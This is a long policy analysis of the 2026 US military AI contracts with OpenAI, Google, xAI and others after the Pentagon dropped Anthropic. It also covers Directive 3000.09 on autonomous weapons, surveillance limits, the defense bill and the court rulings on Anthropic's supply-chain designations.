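Some of the safeguards are more effective than others. A classifier can check what a user types but often can't determine the user's purpose. A request to match names against phone records looks much the same whether the names belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. Cloud hosting keeps the model from running on the weapon itself, but a model on a distant server could still pick a target and send it to the weapon.

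The contract's language on weapons is also weak. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract locks in the laws and policies as they stood in February 2026, even if they later change. But in the published text, only the sentence on testing under Directive 3000.09 includes a date.

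The surveillance language has been much stronger since March 2, when OpenAI and the Pentagon added to it. The new text forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Amodei had complained that the law didn't cover purchased data. The Pentagon therefore accepted a limit from OpenAI that seems to go beyond current law, two days before it delivered the designation letter to Anthropic. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The ban covers only "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon may still be allowed to collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

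OpenAI made these changes under pressure. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

It is unclear if Anthropic could have gotten the same terms as OpenAI. Engadget reported that Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, wrote on X that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". But he seems to have written this before OpenAI got its stronger surveillance language. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer.

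OpenAI's safeguards fit poorly with the no-disable clause in the memo that Trump signed three months later. OpenAI runs and updates its own filters, and its contract gives it full discretion over them. Anthropic had no comparable power over Claude Gov. So OpenAI, which accepted the "all lawful uses" term, may have kept more of the control that the memo targets than Anthropic did. The safeguards could be compatible with the clause if the Pentagon approves each change to the filters, or if OpenAI gave up some of its discretion in its later agreement with the Pentagon, in May. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether either is true.

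### The terms that Google and xAI accepted

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified systems, a few days before OpenAI signed. It accepted "all lawful use", according to Nolan. Lewin mentioned references to existing law and "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms" in the Pentagon's contracts, but xAI doesn't appear to have published any details of its own. The company is now part of SpaceX.

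Google followed with a classified AI deal in late April. The technology news site The Information reported that the deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The contract also mentions the two uses that concerned Anthropic, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a sentence in which the parties agree that the system is not meant for either use and "should not" be used for either without "appropriate human oversight and control".

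Read literally, that sentence might permit mass surveillance with proper supervision, and "should not" sounds more like advice than an obligation. Under the contract, Google also gives up any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. He warned that less of OpenAI's contract is public, so other passages could undermine that guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

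Google still describes its position in much the same way as Anthropic. A spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Google also withdrew in February from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google can decide for itself to withdraw from a project, but once the Pentagon has a general-purpose model on a classified network, Google has to rely on the contract to limit how the model is used.

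Google's terms fit the memo better than OpenAI's, because a supplier that must adjust its filters on request is much less able to stop the government from using a model.

### The eight agreements of May 1

On May 1, five weeks before Trump signed the memo, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gives no other terms.

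| Company | Lawful-use term | Publicly known limits and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | A ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, a conditional limit on weapons, cloud-only hosting and filters that OpenAI controls |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | A statement that the Pentagon should not use the system for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, and filters that Google must adjust on request |
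| SpaceX (xAI) | "All lawful use" | Safety mechanisms that neither side has described |
| Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon | Similar to the others, according to Nolan | None |
| Oracle and Reflection | "Lawful operational use", according to the Pentagon | None |

OpenAI, Google and xAI develop leading models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are involved largely for their computing infrastructure. In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that Reflection had not publicly released any model. She asked him to provide the full text of all eight agreements by July 20, and to say whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. Hegseth does not seem to have answered publicly.

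### The order to use several vendors

Section 4(a) of the memo made this approach a rule for intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It gave them until October 3 to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The stated goal was to close the gap between the models the public can use and those national security staff can use. Trump did not set a minimum number of suppliers or require a backup model for each system, so an agency could follow the order and still depend on one company for a particular task.

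Michael gave two reasons for wanting several suppliers. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), he called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and said the partner in question had not wanted to work on the Pentagon's terms. In September he told Vincent, reasonably, that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the best model changes every month or so and a single supplier might fall behind.

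Each supplier has less bargaining power when there are more of them. When Claude was the only model on classified networks, the Pentagon's alternative to Anthropic was to have no such model there. With several models running, the Pentagon can switch to the next best one. A company that refuses a term can expect to lose the work, while the Pentagon loses only the difference in quality between the two models. Some officials apparently wanted to use this against Anthropic. Warren cited a New York Times report that they hoped the May agreements would push the company to drop its objections to "any lawful use".

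A company acting alone has leverage only if it offers something its rivals can't match. The NSA's continued use of Mythos fits this pattern. A refusal would also matter much more if the leading developers made it together, because the Pentagon could no longer get what it wanted by switching from one to another. OpenAI and Google both said they shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a common position was conceivable in February. But the first company to accept the Pentagon's terms stood to win the contracts, and an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could raise antitrust problems.

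Even a joint refusal by the three or four largest developers would have limited effect. Michael included open-source models among his new sources of supply, and a developer can't take back a model that the Pentagon has already downloaded. Smaller companies are also eager for the work. After the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, generals and investors began calling AI startups in the defense industry, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

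Having several vendors should arguably make the Pentagon more relaxed about usage restrictions. If one supplier won't allow its model in autonomous weapons, the military can use that model for intelligence analysis and choose another for weapons. Michael's worry about losing a tool mid-operation is most serious when there is no substitute. The memo's order to use multiple vendors therefore weakens the case for demanding the "all lawful uses" term from all of them, although a commander may still prefer not to check which uses are permitted for each model.

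All this depends on having other models running, which takes longer than signing agreements. In May it was unclear whether all eight companies had permission to operate on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop. xAI and OpenAI had both agreed by February to join GenAI.mil, but staff got access to Grok and ChatGPT only on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Until then, Google's Gemini was the only major commercial model on the platform.

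### Replacing Claude in Maven

Maven, Palantir's targeting system, was the hardest test of whether the Pentagon could replace Claude. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). On June 8, three days after Trump signed the memo, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

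In September, Michael said Maven had already switched. In October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Maven was still using Claude in March, so if both are right, the switch took no more than a few months.

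Michael went further and told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He may be right, since a newer model might well beat the version of Claude it replaced. But he led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and Palantir sells Maven, so both men had reasons to describe the switch as painless. Accuracy matters far more than speed when a mistake can kill civilians, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison of how accurately the old and new models sort intelligence or identify targets.

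Such comparisons are difficult, as one official's complaint to Vincent shows. The official said a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents or work inside an email inbox, and did not claim that Claude was the better model. GenAI.mil is also a separate platform from Maven.

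The quick replacement supports the Pentagon's policy of using several suppliers, but it also suggests Michael's original fear was somewhat exaggerated. If Palantir could replace Claude within months without disrupting operations, the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic was temporary. Suddenly losing Claude in the middle of a campaign would still have been worse than the planned handover Amodei had offered.

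### Dissent within the industry

Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed it in their personal capacities, so it does not commit either company to anything, but it is evidence that concern about the Pentagon's actions extended beyond Anthropic.

Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter opposing the company's Pentagon agreement when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May, according to Nolan. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called the deal "shameful" because Google couldn't veto any use and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google's managers told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military.

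Current and former Google employees told Nolan that staff have less influence than they did during the 2018 revolt over Project Maven, after years of layoffs and restrictions on internal discussion. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. In 2018, by contrast, it could leave Maven without giving up much of its business.

Industry groups objected to the designation for more commercial reasons. On April 22, four trade associations asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn it in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, which later advised clients on the memo, represented them. The associations complained mainly that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding that affected the whole industry. They did not focus on whether Anthropic was right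 about weapons or surveillance.

The associations said that many of their members build Claude into products they sell to the government, or use it to help create those products. Under federal purchasing rules, this kind of designation applies to anything a contractor uses to perform an affected contract, so a company might have to rework a product because its programmers had used Claude to write part of it. Contractors had spent weeks studying social media posts and shifting official statements to work out what they had to do.

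The associations also argued that the Pentagon had skipped steps that Congress required, including 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. They warned that if officials could do that, technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The largest companies do not seem to have been deterred, since eight of them had agreements with the Pentagon nine days later. Smaller contractors may be more wary, because they have fewer lawyers to interpret the rules and less money to rebuild a product.

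The trade associations filed their brief six weeks before Trump signed the memo. Their complaint about procedure also applies to the memo's termination provision, which doesn't require notice.

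## Autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans under the memo

Trump's memo sets no new limit on either of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. On autonomous weapons, Trump ordered Hegseth to rewrite the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days. On surveillance, he banned agencies from using AI for anything "unauthorized or unlawful", but that ban doesn't cover most of what worried Amodei. Both passages leave decisions about limits to the executive branch, while Congress has been working on its own limits in the annual defense bill.

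### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in 2012. The latest publicly known version took effect on January 25, 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

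Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in March that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. That person must also judge that using the weapon would follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. All of the human judgment can therefore come before launch, and nobody has to approve every shot.

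The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. The vagueness is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defenses and attack drones, but it also makes the standard hard to fail.

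The testing rules are more demanding. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. It must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for more input. The Pentagon must also test changes to the software. Before troops get the weapon, tests must show that the Pentagon can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

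Autonomous weapons that do not fit an exemption need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, holds the research post and is therefore one of the three officials who approve their development.

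The table applies these rules to five uses of AI. The last column is analysis based on the directive's wording.

| Use of AI | Who selects the target | Does the 2023 directive require senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks a tank that an operator chose | The operator | No |
| A laser shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | The laser | No. The directive exempts supervised defenses of this kind if they attack only objects. |
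| Drones search an area for enemy tanks and attack any they find | The drones | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
| Software suggests targets to an officer, who decides whether to strike | The officer | Probably not. The directive covers only weapon systems. |
| An AI agent breaks into an enemy's computer network by itself | The agent | No. The directive excludes cyber capabilities. |

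The second row is close to Michael's favorite example, a laser that protects a base while soldiers sleep. The Pentagon's policy already treats such a weapon as relatively uncontroversial if a person supervises it.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that have claimed otherwise. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

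Anthropic ruled out a whole category of use until models improve, whereas the Pentagon decides weapon by weapon whether the technology is good enough. For now, the two approaches might lead to the same result. The directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, to a degree that depends on how much harm a failure could do. That standard would be hard to meet with a "black box" like a large language model, so reviewers who applied it strictly might well reject a weapon that relied on today's Claude to choose targets.

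But reviewers don't have to be strict, and Hegseth can change the directive without anyone's consent. He needed Anthropic's agreement to change its contract.

### The order to rewrite the directive

Section 3(a) of the memo requires annual reviews in addition to the update due on September 3. It does not direct Hegseth to loosen the rules, and it does not mention human judgment. Its stated aim, in the White House text, is "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That could mean weapons that stay within their orders, suppliers that do not overrule commanders, or both.

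The new version must also agree with section 2 of the memo, which requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI rigorously and keep it controllable. Hegseth could cite the first requirement to shorten the senior reviews, or the second to keep them as they are.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in the Marine Corps, objected to the speed. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or hurried reviews could lead American weapons to kill US or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host US forces. Those countries might respond by restricting American bases or overflights. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by tampering with a badly tested weapon.

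Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26. He asked, among other things, whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk of deliberate incidents, whether it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organization, has staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Outsiders can't easily answer these questions because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

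The Pentagon gave a partial public answer the following week. An unnamed official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also attributed this to Directive 3000.09, under which, the official said, a human operator "has always been in the loop". (Gallego had not yet received a reply, though his deadline had not passed.)

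This description of the directive is wrong. "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack, and the phrase does not appear in the 2023 text. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, made the same point about the earlier version. The Pentagon has senior officials review autonomous weapons for approval, and they would have none to approve if every attack required a human in the loop.

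The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. There are no reports that the US has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive missions. However, commanders could change that practice without new technology, and the existing directive would allow it after review.

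Horowitz is less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues drafted the 2023 version to accommodate new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but they depend on testers to find the problems. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the directive, that office sets standards for realistic tests and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met them. A cut that large could weaken the safeguards even if Hegseth did not change the directive.

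### Whether Hegseth has issued a new version

No new version of Directive 3000.09 seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. Hegseth may have missed the deadline, or he may have issued a version that the Pentagon has not released. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the law requires him to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. If he had issued an update on September 3, the committees should have heard by early October, but they would not have had to announce it.

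The Pentagon has meanwhile been reorganizing to use many more autonomous weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said Ukraine's experience showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", with soldiers and engineers working together to change their drones quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page planning memo dated November 30 that set the next deadlines, including January 7 for nominating a commander. The article does not mention a new directive.

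Hegseth's plans could put a lot of pressure on the 2023 rules. A weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating conditions take it substantially outside what the reviewers approved. That requirement is manageable for a missile that changes every few years but would be much harder to meet for drones whose software changes every few weeks, so Hegseth is likely to look at the rules on modifications for ways to speed up the process.

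Hegseth could also speed up approvals by changing a definition. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It raises the question of whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. Under the directive, a "specific target group" cannot be a general class, such as every tank of a certain model, but the directive doesn't specify whether a group still counts once it has broken up. If he decided that it does, a weapon that searches for scattered tanks could count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

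### AI that recommends targets

Another large gap is software that helps people choose targets but is not part of a weapon. Claude's best-known military use was of this kind. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Early in the war, the US also mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military facility. It is unclear whether Claude played any part in that strike.

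Anthropic's weapons restriction would not have prevented such a mistake, because it applied only when no human was involved. A person who has to approve hundreds of suggested targets a day is involved, but may not have time to notice that one is a school. Directive 3000.09 might not have prevented the mistake either, since it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat this software as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal covers the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets, and decides when and what to strike. Gallego also connected the directive to targeting software, asking how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI recommendations. Extending the directive this way would apply its testing rules to the tools the military uses most. It would also add work to a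 review process that the administration wants to speed up, unless the Pentagon exempted most of the software.

### What the surveillance ban covers

In part of one sentence in the memo's accountability pillar, Trump bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI technologies to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Klare described the ban as protecting US citizens, but those words are not in it. Trump also does not mention mass surveillance or data that agencies buy.

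The word "unlawful" adds little to the ban, because agencies already had to obey the law. "Unauthorized" extends it slightly, since an analyst who used a model to track a former partner would violate the memo even if no statute covered the case. But the memo does not specify who can authorize surveillance, and agencies will presumably rely on their own rules and leaders. The ban therefore restrains individual employees much more than it restrains an agency whose leaders have approved a program.

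In the next sentence, Trump required agencies to follow the Constitution and the laws "safeguarding the privacy of American citizens". He also made commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring accountability "keeps pace with the evolution of AI capabilities". This is the closest he came to Amodei's point that better AI changes what an agency can do with data it may legally hold. But the officials are accountable only for meeting their existing obligations, and the memo adds none for purchased data.

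Phone location data is one example of what this leaves out. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But many apps collect location data too, and brokers sell it. In January 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and did not believe *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchases.

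Suppose an agency looking for spies buys the location history of every phone that has been near a weapons laboratory. An AI system could work out where each phone spends the night, match that address to a name and list the other phones it regularly meets. Analysts could always do this for a few suspects, but a model could do it for 100,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. If the agency's lawyers consider the purchase legal and its director approves the project, the memo's ban would not stop it.

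Anthropic's restriction probably would have, and the language on purchased data that OpenAI added to its contract in March might too. In this respect, the Pentagon has promised OpenAI more than Trump's memo requires.

The civil liberties group EPIC dismissed the memo's language on rights as "lip service", and it is mostly right about this passage. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology have long argued that buying data lets agencies get around the warrant requirement. Their argument does not depend on AI, though AI makes it more urgent.

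The administration's supporters can reply that elected officials should close the gap, if there is one. Michael argued in February that surveillance law has already been through the democratic process and that voters did not choose Anthropic to improve on it. This is a strong argument about who should write the law, but a weaker one for requiring a company to sell a product for every use the law allows. A company that declines leaves the law unchanged, and the agency can look for another supplier. Michael's argument was most persuasive when Claude was the only model on classified networks, because Anthropic's refusal came close to setting policy for the whole department.

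In April 2024 the House tried to close this gap by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying some data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Both civil liberties groups supported it, but the Senate never voted on it. Michael could treat that outcome as a democratic decision to leave the law alone, but Amodei could just as plausibly treat it as an example of Congress failing to keep up.

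### Who should set the limits

The administration says commanders and agency heads should apply the law, under the president's direction. The Pentagon official told NOTUS that the people who use an AI tool and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for keeping its use legal. Military leaders know the mission and can act quickly, and a soldier who breaks the law, unlike a program, can be punished. But the same department writes the rules, grants exceptions to them and keeps most of the results secret. Directive 3000.09 is a weak check on Hegseth because he can rewrite it.

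Nguyen, who is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Congress to decide. Horowitz also thinks Congress could help by passing a law that keeps humans central to decisions about force. A statute would bind future defense secretaries as well as the current one, and lawmakers would have to debate most of it in public. But Congress is slow, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology might be outdated in six months. His objection applies mostly to technical details, which Congress could leave to the Pentagon while writing the principle into law.

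Anthropic's claim to a role rests largely on its knowledge of its own model. That knowledge is most relevant to weapons, because Anthropic trained Claude and probably understands its errors better than a commander does. The company has much less of an advantage on surveillance. Its engineers can explain how well a model combines personal records, but whether the government should be allowed to combine them is a privacy question on which Anthropic has no special authority.

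Even on weapons, a contract is an awkward way to apply what the company knows. As the Altius example shows, the same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the orders its operators follow. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model would not find out if those orders changed. The Pentagon could use Anthropic's knowledge better by requiring developers to give the senior reviewers their test results and a list of known failures. The reviewers would still make the decision, but it would be harder for them to claim later that nobody had warned them. The 2023 directive does not seem to require anything like this.

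### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could set limits through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, five days after Trump signed the memo. According to Liang, the draft largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the main text.

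The Senate draft would write the directive's senior review process into law. This may be its most important effect, because Hegseth could no longer remove the reviews by issuing a new directive. The draft is also more specific about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses.

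These provisions would not enact Anthropic's restriction on weapons. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only absolute ban in this area is on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. That could be stricter than Trump's memo, depending on how the final text defines the protected groups. But Liang found the draft's protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, and neither account mentions a rule on purchased data. If the draft has no such rule, the location-tracking project described above might still be legal.

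Several senators introduced separate bills in June. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would go further than the committee's draft on nuclear weapons by banning the use of AI to target them. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," she told NOTUS. Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also introduced proposals, and the committee's draft includes large parts of Kelly's.

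The House version is much more deferential. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let the Pentagon decide most of them. The House Armed Services Committee approved that version on June 5, the same day Trump ordered an update himself, so this part of the bill may add little to what Hegseth already had to do.

The bill then stalled over other matters. In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because they objected to Trump's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House leaders also arranged to attach it to the SAVE America Act, a contentious voter identification bill that Senate Republican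 leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

The full Senate had still not passed a version of the bill by October 15, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). None of these fights was about AI limits, but the limits can become law this way only if the bill passes with them in it.

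The Pentagon also needs Congress to pass legislation for the Autonomous Warfare Command to operate as Hegseth intends. The Senate draft would create a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. Lawmakers therefore have some leverage and could make the weapons rules a condition of creating the command. But the officials planning it wrote in their November 30 memo that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

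## The court rulings and what they mean for the memo

In August 2026, a judge in California threw out one of the government's supply-chain risk designations of Anthropic and ruled that agencies could not lawfully carry out Trump's order to stop using Claude. But in September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation, so the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic. The courts' reasoning helps show what an agency could do if it used NSPM-11 to end Anthropic's contracts, although neither court ruled on the memo itself.

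### Why there are two cases

Anthropic filed two cases because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes, as Lawfare explained in its live coverage of a hearing in California. Congress wrote 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252) for the Pentagon, out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (section 4713), is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit to challenge a section 4713 decision. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court.

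| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Warning to the company | Not required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an agency can delay if the need is urgent |
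| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

Both statutes require officials to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Their definitions of risk are similar, but section 4713's is looser. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 lists much the same acts, but anyone can be the source of the risk, and the last act is to "otherwise manipulate" the product. An American company that trains its own model is easier to describe as a person who might manipulate it than as an adversary who might subvert it.

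### The injunction and judgment in California

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily suspended Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers or take any other lawful step that was open to it before Trump and Hegseth posted on February 27. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction.

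On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing without the speech.

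Government lawyers argued that the case was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had explained in private and in public what limits it thought the government's use of AI should have. She cited a 2018 Supreme Court decision that said contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Her evidence of motive was the insults in the February 27 posts and Michael's risk assessment, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

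The government's better argument was that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because it came two days before Amodei's public refusal and depended only on whether Anthropic accepted the "all lawful uses" term. Lin replied that the restrictions had been in place for two years, and that nobody called them a security risk until the dispute had reached the press. She also thought the government had conceded that accepting the term would not have saved Anthropic, since it now said the company might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Her second point seems weak, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way out.

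Her conclusion is more convincing as an explanation of how far the government went. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon would drop Anthropic as a supplier, but not why the Treasury had to drop it too, or why Hegseth forbade military contractors from doing even unrelated business with the company.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The Constitution requires a fair procedure when the government damages a company's reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The government could have skipped that step in an emergency, but she saw no evidence of one. Secrecy did not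 justify skipping it either, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

Lin wrote that section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon also made procedural mistakes. Its notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, which made the reasons look like an afterthought. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorized it.

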